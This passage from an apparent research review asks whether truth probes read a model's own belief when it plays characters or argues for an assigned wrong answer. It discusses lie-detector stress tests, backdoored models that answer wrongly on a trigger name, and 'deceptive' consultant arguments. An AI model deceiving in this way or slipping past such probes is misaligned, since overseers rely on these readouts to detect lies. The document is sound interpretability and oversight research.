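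The direction may also have changed meaning. Lampinen and colleagues warn of this, and the reorganised concepts in Kozlowski and colleagues' study make it plausible. But if the direction no longer tracked truth at all, it should also have failed on general facts, and Lampinen and colleagues' supervised direction did not. It may still track truth for general facts but not for the topic under discussion. Lampinen and colleagues did not report retraining a probe on topic questions after the conversation, so the failure of their fixed direction does not show that Gemma stopped representing the truth.

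Neither study separates a character's belief from its answer, because the characters mostly say what they believe. The main exception is opposite day, where the original direction followed the answer. An insincere character would help separate belief from answer. Separating a character's belief from the truth on ordinary facts requires a character who disagrees with those facts, such as a historical figure or a persona told to deny them.

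## Evidence that the readout keeps to the default assistant's beliefs

Three studies tested characters who deny ordinary facts. The characters were someone whose name models had learned to associate with wrong answers, historical figures such as Charles Darwin, and committed believers such as flat-earthers. In most of the results, the readout stayed closer to the ordinary assistant's answer than to the character's. This seems to conflict with the conversations in which Gemma's readout followed its role, especially since one of the three studies tested the same Gemma model.

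### Alice's knowledge in Bob's answers

Mallen and colleagues made their "quirky" models by fine-tuning open models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 41 + 27 = 78. The prompt in Jayabahu's main game included the right answer, but the arithmetic prompts don't, so the model has to work it out.

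The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts, froze them and applied them to Bob's. They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovered:

share recovered = (A − A_floor) / (A_ceiling − A_floor)

Here A is the frozen probe's AUROC for truth on Bob's prompts. The ceiling is the AUROC of a truth probe on Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers. A share of 0 means the frozen probe does no better than a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and a share of 1 means it works as well on Bob's prompts as on Alice's.

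The best method, a logistic regression that takes both halves of a contrast pair as input, recovered 89% of the gap. When trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it still recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

Mallen and colleagues took these results from the earliest layer where a probe came within 5% of its best performance above chance on prompts like those it was trained on, because later layers sometimes followed the output. The training contexts also mattered, as contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap on hard questions when trained on Alice's easy prompts, but only 15% when trained on all prompts, including Bob's. This agrees with the earlier evidence against training an unsupervised probe on arguers.

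Before running the experiments, Mallen and colleagues considered three ways a model might store what its characters know. First, each character's knowledge might be readable only when that character is present. Second, all of it might be readable all the time. Third, under their "chameleon" hypothesis, only the truth, or the view of some typical character, is always present, and the model adjusts its output to fit the context. The transfer from Alice to Bob is evidence against the first possibility. But Bob is little more than a keyword attached to a rule for making mistakes, so a model could work out the right answer and then apply the rule without representing anyone who believes the result.

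### Darwin and the aether

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical characters from past eras, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each one, they generated 120 "era-believed" statements, which are false but which the character would have accepted. One of Darwin's is that a luminiferous aether transmits light. They compared these with 120 "era-false" statements on similar topics, which the character would also have rejected, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. A readout that follows the character's beliefs should rise for the aether statement but not for the one about the Sun.

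They induced the historical characters in four ways, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B:

- a system prompt that describes the character's identity, era, style and knowledge
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, in the first person and without the character's name
- persona fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character
- character training, which teaches the model to prefer responses that fit a written account of the character's worldview, and then trains it on self-descriptions in character

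For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful data, here bad medical advice, makes it misbehave much more widely. They gave these models no historical character and tested them on other false statements, including denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people who committed them.

The models took on the historical characters. All of Llama's answers about its identity were in character with the system prompt, and 98.4% were after persona fine-tuning. The biographical questions worked less well, and the share of in-character answers reached about 50% with all 32 questions.

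The truth probes learned from Marks and Tegmark's statements. To compare models, Sturgeon and colleagues put the scores on a common scale:

calibrated score = (s − m_false) / (m_true − m_false)

where s is the average score of the statements under test, and m_false and m_true are the averages for ordinary false and true statements. A score of 0 is typical of a false statement and 1 of a true one. The calibrated shift is the score after training minus the score before it, so +0.05 is a twentieth of the distance from false to true.

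| Llama 3.3 70B | Calibrated shift | Stands by the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning raised the score of false statements that were believed in the character's era from about 0.38 to 0.43, while true statements that the character would have accepted scored 0.86. Speaking as Darwin therefore had little effect on how the model represented claims about the aether, although the false statements believed in that era already scored well above typical false ones before the training.

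The three shifts are not strictly comparable. The emergent misalignment figure comes from layer 56 and from the statements about atrocities. The character training figure comes from layer 30, and the paper also describes it as a difference between era-believed and era-false statements. At layer 56, that difference is +0.201. Layer 56 is the safer choice because a probe trained on bare text still ranked true statements above false ones in chat format there (AUROC 0.92), but fell to chance at layers 24 to 30.

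The estimate also depends on the choice of probe. Character training rotated the truth direction, so Sturgeon and colleagues retrained the probe on each trained model. The difference at layer 56 shrinks to +0.04 with the original probe frozen, and grows to +0.39 with the original direction but new calibration points from the trained model. All these estimates are positive, but they vary so much that the size of the effect is uncertain. The result for emergent misalignment is firmer, with a shift for statements denying atrocities of +0.29 on the retrained probe and +0.48 on the frozen one.

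### Why a protection gap of +0.93 is not a large change of belief

Sturgeon and colleagues also report a much larger number for persona fine-tuning, which they call the protection gap:

protection gap = Δ(era-believed) − Δ(era-false)

Δ is the change in a category's average score after the model takes on the character. At layer 56, the gap was +0.93 for persona fine-tuning, +0.86 for the system prompt, +0.56 for character training and +0.46 for 32 biographical questions.

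These numbers are in the probe's raw units, before any conversion to the scale from 0 to 1. The gap can be positive even if the era-believed statements move away from "true". At layer 30, where the paper gives the two changes separately, the system prompt lowered the readout by 0.91 for era-believed statements, such as claims about the aether, and by 1.88 for era-false ones. The gap is therefore −0.91 − (−1.88) = +0.97. Every category fell, including simple true facts, which fell by 2.38. Lampinen and colleagues saw a similar shift after the consciousness conversation, when factual and non-factual answers both drifted towards the "non-factual" side.

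The protection gap therefore measures how selective the change is, and the calibrated shift measures how far the false statements moved towards the true ones. The two measures rank the methods differently, since character training has a smaller protection gap than persona fine-tuning but a larger calibrated shift.

Some of the gap also has little to do with the particular character. On Llama at layer 30, the gap was +0.88 for the 32 biographical questions, +0.67 for facts about the other characters' lives, and about +0.33 for neutral encyclopedia facts. On the smaller Qwen 3 8B, the gap was positive only for the matching biography.

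### Standing by a claim

The last two columns of the table come from behavioural tests. Sturgeon and colleagues put a claim that people of the era believed in the model's own turn, then responded, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another language model judged whether the model's answer stood by the claim. In a separate test, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

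After persona fine-tuning, Llama stood by 64.9% of the true statements that the character would have accepted, but only 14.2% of the era-believed ones. It often backed down without leaving the role. In one example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the model, speaking as Darwin, is challenged about the aether and admits that it is no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty.

They interpret replies like this as a sign of weak commitment to the character's false beliefs, but the prompt described Darwin as modest, careful about speculation and willing to acknowledge uncertainty. A model that fully represented Darwin's beliefs might give the same reply. The low average rate across all 15 characters is better evidence, since their descriptions were not all the same.

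Standing by a claim does not by itself show belief either. The models with emergent misalignment defended false statements in every category, including neutral facts whose probe scores had barely changed. Sturgeon and colleagues attribute this to general rigidity. Behaviour and readout agreed somewhat better for the historical characters. After persona fine-tuning, the model stood by about 7% of claims scoring one standard deviation below average on the probe and about 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above.

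Oversight experiments usually prompt a model to argue rather than train it to, so the system-prompt condition is the closest to a consultant. The system prompt left the truth representation almost unchanged. But the probe read statements in the user's turn that the model might never have made itself.

### Flat-earthers who write their own answers

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) studies falsehoods that models produce themselves. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions in a short sentence, once as one of 15 "anti-factual" personas and once as a helpful assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses. The personas include present-day ones such as flat-earthers and astrologers, fictional ones, and historical ones such as a medieval physician. A typical system prompt is just "You are a staunch flat-earther." The prompts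 could describe the persona but could not tell the model how to answer.

The study defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the default belief. To establish that belief, von Klinski and colleagues sampled five answers to each question from the ordinary assistant and discarded the question if the assistant's answer was wrong. The truth and the default belief therefore agree on every remaining question. The results can show that a probe does not follow the persona, but not whether it follows the truth or the default belief.

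In the simplest comparison, all the true answers come from the assistant prompt and all the false ones from a persona prompt, so a probe could score perfectly just by detecting the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers under the same persona prompt. For example, the true answer about the Moon landing appears as the reply of a "staunch conspiracy theorist".

They also built three tests in which another property points away from the truth:

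- Likelihood: a scoring rule rewards wrong answers, and the model has seen many earlier rounds with wrong answers. The false answer is always the more likely continuation.
- Persona belief: the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her.
- Compliance: the prompt requires an answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, or the reverse when the prompt requires round ones.

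A probe that tracks one of these properties instead of truth should score near 0 on the corresponding test. The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes, and every column except the last is for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance | Same persona prompt, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements and negations | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 | 0.823 |
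| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.668 |
| True facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 | 0.201 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.595 |
| Truthful and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.934 |
| Chat-format statements plus forced-opposite answers (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 |

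The score of Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when both answers appeared under the same persona prompt. It was 0.991 when both appeared under the assistant prompt, so inserting an answer that the model would not have written in that context does not by itself explain the drop.

Compliance was the hardest test on Llama. Every older probe in the table usually ranked the wrong answer in the right brackets above the correct answer in the wrong brackets. A consultant defending an assigned answer is also following an instruction, so these probes might score a false assigned answer too highly. But the test concerns only formatting, and its results do not predict performance on the personas very well. The probe trained on truthful and false replies to the same prompt had the lowest compliance score in the table, 0.032, yet scored 0.901 under the shared persona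 prompt.

### The forced-opposite probe

Von Klinski and colleagues designed the new probe to avoid these problems. They trained it on simple statements and their negations, like earlier probes, but also on what they call forced-opposite questions. In one example, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data contain both answers, with "Yes" labelled true and "No" labelled false. The model assigns more than 99% of the probability to the false but obedient answer, so a probe that relied on likelihood or obedience would get these examples wrong.

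Like Jayabahu's training on both allies and rivals, the remedy makes the truth and the instructed answer differ. Under the shared persona prompt, the new probe scored 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4.

Part of this improvement comes from reading the probe at a different token. The plain-statement probe read the last token of the answer, and moving it to the marker that ends the model's turn alone raised its score on Llama from 0.607 to 0.898. The probe trained on chat-format data scored 0.885 on Llama, and adding forced-opposite questions to that data raised the score to 0.975. These questions seem to matter more on Gemma 4, where the chat-format probe scored only 0.215 and the new one scored 0.988, although the new probe's training data there also included an extra set of statements about chemical symbols.

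The new training data have a gap of their own. In every forced-opposite example, the true answer disobeys the instruction. The probe could therefore have learned to reward disobedience as well as truth. Suppose it adds 1 for a true answer and subtracts 1 for a false one, and also adds 2 for disobeying an instruction about the answer and subtracts 2 for obeying it:

| Prompt | True answer | False answer |
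|---|---|---|
| Assigns the false answer | 1 + 2 = 3 | −1 − 2 = −3 |
| Assigns no answer | 1 | −1 |
| Assigns the true answer | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 + 2 = 1 |

This probe would be right in the first two rows and wrong in the last. The shared-persona and compliance tests resemble the first row, because the true answer always goes against the persona or the formatting rule. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers under the ordinary assistant prompt, as in the middle row, the new probe scored 0.978. They did not test a prompt that assigns the true answer, though half of all consultants receive one. There is no direct evidence that the new probe favors answers that disobey the prompt, but its high scores so far do not rule this out.

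### Why readouts stay put in some experiments and swing in others

Von Klinski and colleagues and Lampinen and colleagues both tested Gemma 3 27B, so the choice of model cannot explain why the new probe mostly kept to the default belief while the other readout reversed. The experiments differ in several other ways:

| | Lampinen and colleagues | von Klinski and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
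|---|---|---|---|
| Whose turn holds the statement | The model's | The model's | The user's |
| Context before it | Conversations of several turns | A short persona prompt | A persona prompt or up to 32 short exchanges, with or without training |
| Topics | Consciousness, chakras | Facts the assistant reliably gets right | Outdated beliefs |
| Probe training included instructed false answers | Yes | Yes, for the new probe | No |
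| Result | Reversed on the topic of the conversation | New probe mostly kept to the default belief | Small shift for prompts and persona fine-tuning |

Whether a statement is in the user's turn or the model's seems to matter less than the other differences between the studies. The readout might have moved so little in the historical study because the user made the statements, and a model playing Darwin has not endorsed what the user says. But Sturgeon and colleagues found much the same when they put the statements in the model's turn. The answers in von Klinski and colleagues' study were in the model's turn too.

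Von Klinski and colleagues studied only single-turn conversations, and they acknowledge that models often drift into such personas over longer ones. Length alone is probably not what matters. Sturgeon and colleagues' 32 biographical exchanges form a fairly long conversation, but they are about the character's life, not the disputed claims. In the chakras conversation, the model had already made claims about the topic in its own turns, much as a consultant has by the third round of a debate.

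*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) offers some evidence that repeating an answer can raise its readout. Tran trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a question was correct, froze it, and applied it again after the user's next message. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose when the model repeated a wrong answer after the user asked again, and also when it switched from a wrong answer to the correct one. A readout of truth should rise only when the model switches to the correct answer. But Tran applied the probe to the last layer, where probes are more likely to follow the output, and the pattern did not hold on new questions for four other models.

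**Settled or contested topics.** The consciousness questions are contested, and Gemma already got some of the chakra questions wrong before that conversation. Von Klinski and colleagues, by contrast, had removed questions that the assistant got wrong. Belief in spiritual forces does not cause a reversal by itself, since under the shared persona prompt the new probe scored 0.999 for the astrologer on Gemma 3 and 0.843 for a life coach who teaches "quantum manifestation". The difference may be how firmly the model holds the default belief, but neither study varied this separately.

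**Probe training data.** The probes in the table scored from 0.201 to 0.934 on the same Gemma 3 answers under the same persona prompts, so whether the readout follows the persona depends heavily on the probe. But Lampinen and colleagues' readout reversed even though their training data also included instructed false answers. Their probe read a bare "Yes" or "No", which means nothing without the question and the conversation before it. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe read the end of a full sentence, such as a statement that the Moon landing was real. Reading a full sentence may make the score less dependent on the role, but neither group compared the two formats on the same conversation.

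Layer choice is a less likely explanation, because the reversal in Gemma was not confined to particular layers.

These comparisons suggest that a brief role prompt usually leaves the readout of settled facts close to the default assistant's belief, at least for a probe trained to separate truth from obedience. Several turns of claims on a less settled topic can reverse the readout. The chakras conversation fits this account least well, because Gemma answered most of those questions correctly beforehand. Neither study applied the new probe after that conversation, a test that would show whether the probe or the context makes the difference.

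Some differences between probes have no clear explanation. The chat-format probe scored 0.000 on the persona-belief test in Gemma 3 and 1.000 in Gemma 4, although the training statements were the same. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain to be found. The new probe did worst on fictional characters, scoring 0.693 for a Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models learn so much about fictional worlds in training that facts about them become entangled with facts about reality.

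## Confidence, likelihood and plausibility as rival readings

A probe may measure something other than belief even if it keeps favoring the assistant's ordinary answer while the model argues for a different one. When an assistant answers sincerely, the answer it takes to be true is usually also the most likely text and the one it states with the most certainty. A probe trained on such answers could learn to track any of these properties.

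### Five quantities that an assignment separates

Suppose a model in its ordinary assistant role takes it to be 95% probable that Venus is hotter on average than Mercury. The table gives illustrative values for five quantities before and after an experimenter tells the model to argue that Mercury is hotter.

| Quantity | Ordinary assistant, answering Venus | Consultant, defending Mercury |
|---|---|---|
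| Probability of the proposition that Venus is hotter | 0.95 | 0.95, if the role leaves the belief unchanged |
| Likelihood of the text: how expected each sentence is at that point | Venus sentence more likely | Mercury sentence more likely |
| Predicted correctness of the answer the model is giving | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Expressed certainty | High, for Venus | High, for Mercury |
| Difficulty of the question for this model | Low | Low |

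The probability that a proposition about the planets is true doesn't depend on who is speaking. Predicted correctness is the probability that the answer the model is giving is right, so it falls when the model is assigned an answer it rates as less probable. The two are equal for the ordinary assistant only because it gives the answer it rates as more probable.

If a frozen probe learned text likelihood or expressed certainty, it will favour Mercury, which a researcher could mistake for a change of belief. If it learned predicted correctness, it will score the consultant's own claim low, as a lie detector should. Difficulty is the same for both sentences, so it cannot favour either, but it can make a probe look accurate when researchers pool many questions. When the consultant defends Venus instead, every quantity except difficulty favours Venus, so researchers can separate these quantities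 only by using consultants assigned wrong answers.

### What the likelihood control rules out

Marks and Tegmark tested the likelihood reading on statements where truth and likelihood diverge. In Llama 2 70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log-probability is 0.85 for city statements and 0.95 for Spanish translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 for their negations. They trained a likelihood probe on 10,000 passages, each ending in either the token that an earlier Llama model ranked most likely or the one it ranked 100th. The probe's accuracy fell below chance on some sets where the correlation is negative. By contrast, adding negated city statements to a truth probe's training data improved its transfer to negated translations, even though truth and likelihood are negatively correlated in both sets.

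Likelihood therefore cannot be the whole explanation for their results, but a readout could still combine truth with some likelihood. The likelihood component might matter little in bare statements. After several paragraphs in praise of Mercury, the two sentences may differ much more in likelihood, and that component could outweigh truth. Marks and Tegmark did not test this, and they explicitly exclude text that is false because the prompt asks for a wrong answer. Von Klinski and colleagues came closer with an in-context test in which earlier rounds made the false answer more likely, and several probes still favoured the true one.

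The likelihood direction also changed the model's output more than its accuracy would suggest. When Marks and Tegmark added the difference-of-averages version to false translations in Llama 2 70B, it scored 0.68 on their scale from 0 to 1, while directions trained on true and false statements scored between 0.58 and 0.81. In the opposite test, which pushes true statements towards "FALSE", the likelihood direction scored only 0.27 and the others scored at least 0.89. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the effect may arise because truth and likelihood match closely in the translations, the only statements they used for this test. So a direction's influence on a model's verdict is weak evidence that the direction represents truth rather than likelihood, unless the test includes statements where the two differ.

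Plausibility is harder to rule out, because a false claim can sound reasonable without being a likely string of words. In a historical study, Sturgeon and colleagues found that false but once widely believed statements scored well above typical falsehoods on their truth probe, even before any persona fine-tuning. They acknowledge that the probe may respond to coherence or likelihood in such statements. They also trained a separate probe to tell claims that people of the era believed from claims they rejected, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. This suggests that the truth probe does not simply measure how acceptable a claim was at the time, but it does not explain the high scores before fine-tuning.

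### A frozen probe in a continuing conversation

Some probes learn from a model's own answers, labelled right or wrong, rather than from prewritten statements. A model usually endorses its right answers, so these labels cannot separate correctness from the model's judgement. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, built cases where the two conflict. In high-confidence conflicts, directions trained on correctness labels often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. The pattern persisted after controls for answer likelihood and length. A probe that follows the model's judgement might be useful to a researcher who wants to know what the model believed, but when a model is prompted to argue an assigned answer, its judgement of that answer could be part of the role.

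Tran's frozen probe was also trained on the correctness of a model's first answers. After the first answer, the user asks again, agrees, or objects and supplies an answer. Tran compared the probe's readout with the model's stated confidence, the likelihood of the answer's tokens, and P(True), the probability that the model gives to "true" when asked to judge its own answer. If all four measured one underlying belief, they should rise and fall together.

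The table gives their average changes between the first and second answers, on 200 trivia questions in Qwen2.5-7B:

| User's second message | Stated confidence | Text likelihood | Frozen probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Agrees with the answer | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.002 |
| Objects and supplies a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
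| Objects and supplies the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

The probe's readout moved with the answer the model kept. It rose by 0.38 on answers that stayed wrong when the user asked again, and by 0.64 when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one the user supplied. It fell by 0.35 when an objection led the model to abandon a right answer. P(True) rose by only 0.012 on the answers that stayed wrong.

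These changes partly reflect how Tran trained the probe. The probe had learned from the first-turn answers, so it separated them perfectly, scoring wrong answers near 0 and right ones near 1. Almost any disturbance would then raise the scores of wrong answers and lower those of right ones. Tran therefore retrained the probe without the test questions. On wrong answers that the model kept, the readout still rose by 0.32 on Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.20 on Llama 3 8B. The rise on Qwen2 7B was too small to distinguish from zero, and the readout fell on Mistral 7B and Phi-4. On Qwen2.5-14B, it rose when the user agreed but fell when the user asked again. The persistence reading therefore has good support in only one or two models. These checks also cover only wrong answers that a model kept, so a general upward shift in second answers could contribute to the result.

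Qwen2.5-7B's answer stayed wrong in 81 cases, and in 67 of them the model repeated it exactly. The readout still rose by 0.40 on average in those 67 cases (with the original probe), so different wording does not explain the rise. If a truth probe behaved this way, a consultant that named Mercury in each of three rounds could raise the readout for Mercury without raising its own estimate of that answer's probability.

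The signals also differed in how well they ranked right answers above wrong ones. After the user objected with a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC on new questions fell from 0.85 to 0.65, and text likelihood's fell from 0.85 to 0.63. P(True) stayed at about 0.86, while stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.73. These figures come from one model and one set of questions.

### Stated confidence and the chance of being right

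Earlier studies of single answers had already found that stated confidence does not reliably match accuracy. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question, rated their confidence, and later decided whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Across four models and two sets of questions, ratings in words predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65, while calibrated probabilities of the answer options reached 0.62 to 0.80. The ratings predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13. For the option probabilities, the difference was about 0.02.

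This could happen even if the ratings were only a noisy estimate of correctness, because a model might withhold any answer with a low rating. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings explained by the option probabilities. The remainder still predicted the decision but hardly predicted correctness. Stated confidence thus seems to include a readiness to stand behind an answer, which a model also needs when it is told to argue for one.

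In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used one probe to predict how often the model answers a question correctly over 50 attempts and another to predict the confidence it states. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the two probe directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so they were nearly perpendicular. Roger's experiments with contrast-consistent search showed that perpendicular probes can still give related scores, so it helps that Miao and Ungar also compared average activations. In that comparison, the similarity between high confidence and high accuracy reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. A consultant also works out its case and expresses certainty in one response, but Miao and Ungar did not tell the model which answer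 to give.

Stated confidence also depends heavily on how researchers ask for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, had five Qwen2.5 models express confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as a verbal label, or by choosing whether to answer or pass. Rank correlations between these formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. About 87% of numerical ratings were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on more than a quarter of those same questions when a wrong answer would lose them points.

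### Easy to defend and probably false

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked models separately about defending an answer and about its truth. After answering, the model rated its confidence in defending the answer if challenged, based on how coherent, persuasive and consistent its reasoning was. It also estimated the probability that the answer was factually correct, regardless of how persuasive it was. Each scale had ten categories, which Asad and colleagues converted to numbers between 0 and 1. They call the first rating commitment, c, and the second belief, b, and measure the gap between them:

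Γ = c − b

An arguer can have high commitment to an answer and low belief in it without contradicting itself. The case for Mercury as the hottest planet rests on true premises, such as its closeness to the Sun, and a judge who knows little astronomy is unlikely to bring up Venus's thick atmosphere. A consultant could reasonably rate the answer 0.75 for defence and 0.05 for truth. A true answer can rate low for defence and high for truth if the evidence for it is hard to explain.

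The experiments used Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. Some prompts required a factually incorrect answer, stated either plainly or in an honest-seeming way. Among the responses that another model judged deceptive, average belief was between 0.05 and 0.12, and average commitment was between 0.21 and 0.52. Commitment was higher than belief but not high. It rose when the prompt also required maximum certainty. On scenarios about ethical decisions, Qwen's commitment rose from 0.44 to 0.85, while its belief fell from 0.07 to 0.05. Some of the rise in commitment may come from the model following that prompt's instruction to give the highest confidence rating it could justify, but the same instruction did not raise the belief rating.

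A model told to answer incorrectly could also report low belief in its answer because the instruction implies that the answer is wrong. Asad and colleagues checked this by showing the model its answer again in a new context, without the instruction. On two sets of scenarios with conflicting incentives, belief typically rose but remained between 0.07 and 0.27. In the same scenarios under a neutral prompt, Qwen and GLM rated their belief in deceptive answers at 0.16 to 0.56 in the new context, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for other answers. This matters for consultants because their prompts may name an answer without indicating whether it is right.

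Belief ratings failed for some models with backdoors, which had learned to answer wrongly whenever a prompt contained an irrelevant trigger. When the trigger was a female name, versions of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-72B gave their wrong answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. The training may have changed what these models believe or only what they report, and the ratings cannot show which.

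A good argument is not a reliable sign of belief either. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models debating subjective questions were more persuasive when defending positions they already held, but their arguments against those positions were rated higher in quality in direct comparisons. A researcher could collect both of Asad and colleagues' ratings from consultants and test which one a truth probe tracks. If it tracks commitment, a strong case for Mercury would raise the probe's score for Mercury even when the model believes the answer is false.

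### How a probe can succeed by recognising hard questions

A probe can predict whether answers are right without assessing any of them. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 30 of 100 hard ones. A probe that scores every answer to an easy question 1 and every answer to a hard question 0 will rank a random right answer above a random wrong one with probability

(90/120) × (70/80) ≈ 0.66.

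Ties occur with probability 0.31, and counting them as half gives an AUROC of about 0.81. But the probe gives all answers to a question the same score, so its AUROC within a question is 0.5.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a real case of this problem in a 2.6-billion-parameter looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token. The model answered synthetic logic questions, and a probe read the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, using only responses that had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the token probabilities.

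Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions and gave the baseline simple facts about each one, such as the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. The baseline now scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the improvement was within the margin of error. Across questions, most of the probe's apparent advantage disappeared once the baseline had these indicators of difficulty.

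Comparing answers to the same question gave clearer evidence. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. Question difficulty cannot explain that difference, but other surface properties might. In a larger set of pairs, the probe succeeded 76% of the time when the wrong response stated its answer earlier than the right one did, and only 52% of the time otherwise. A classifier that used only the words in the prompt and those 48 tokens did as well as the probe. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probe's 53% was too close to chance to be conclusive.

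Question difficulty may also explain other results about confidence. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict, before a model answers, whether its sampled answers will disagree. In 9 of 11 tests on factual recall, a classifier that used only the question's words did at least as well as the probe at the layer where the probe first became informative. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe also reads the end of the prompt, before any answer exists, so it measures how hard the question is for the model and cannot assess a particular answer.

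*Inside-Out* (2025) raises a related objection to tests that classify single statements. A model may identify an answer as wrong, or be uncertain about it, without being able to identify the right one. The paper therefore tests whether a probe ranks the right answer above the other candidates for the same question.

### Controls for an arguer's readout

For a consultant, the within-question comparison is a subtraction. Suppose the score of answer a to question q is d(q) + r(q, a), where d depends only on the question and r on the answer as well. The difference between the Venus and Mercury sentences is then

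[d(q) + r(q, Venus)] − [d(q) + r(q, Mercury)] = r(q, Venus) − r(q, Mercury).

Difficulty cancels, and so does anything else that affects both sentences equally. Likelihood and the assigned answer do not, because they favour one sentence.

To control for likelihood, a researcher can measure the probability the model assigns to each sentence at the point where the probe reads it, after the consultant's argument. Pairs with roughly equal probabilities give a fair comparison. They may be rare, since a persuasive speech for Mercury makes the Mercury sentence more likely, and those that exist may come mostly from weak arguments. Pairs in which the false sentence is more likely are also useful. If the readout is still higher for the true sentence, likelihood can't explain the result, but if it is higher for the false one, the result is ambiguous. Even exact matching would not rule out every rival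 reading, since Lu's probes followed the model's own judgement after a control for likelihood.

Researchers need to measure the model's confidence before they assign an answer, because any confidence it states afterwards may reflect its commitment to the role. *AI Debaters* recorded models' beliefs before its debates, and von Klinski and colleagues sampled five answers from the ordinary assistant. When there are two fixed options, the model's probability for each, or the logit margin between them, measures confidence more finely than a stated rating.

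These earlier measurements also make the competing readings testable. If the readout follows the probability that the model gives a proposition by default, it should differ greatly between the two sentences where the model was 95% sure and only slightly where it was 55% sure. Questions on which the model was confidently wrong would show whether the readout follows this probability or the truth itself.

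## Probing a model while it argues for an assigned answer

The studies described so far used games, characters and conversations that only partly resemble arguing. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) probed models that, like a consultant, had just written an argument for an assigned answer.

### An experiment on arguments for right and wrong answers

Boxo and colleagues took questions on subjects such as marketing, nutrition, jurisprudence and moral disputes from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects. They reduced each question to one right option and one wrong one. To discard unsuitable questions, they had a language model rate how much each question depended on factual recall and how easily someone could persuade an expert of each option. Four Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and two DeepSeek reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion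 then wrote short arguments for both options.

The prompt named the option to defend, allowed the model to put persuasiveness before accuracy, and told it to be confident and ignore the other option. The wording was the same whether the option was right or wrong. An evaluator model then checked that each argument supported the assigned option, left out the other one, and used persuasive, formal language.

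An argument counted as "deceptive" if it defended the option that MMLU's answer key marks as wrong. The paper describes no step in which the models chose an option for themselves. The label therefore depends only on the answer key and the option the experimenters assigned, and doesn't measure what the model believed.

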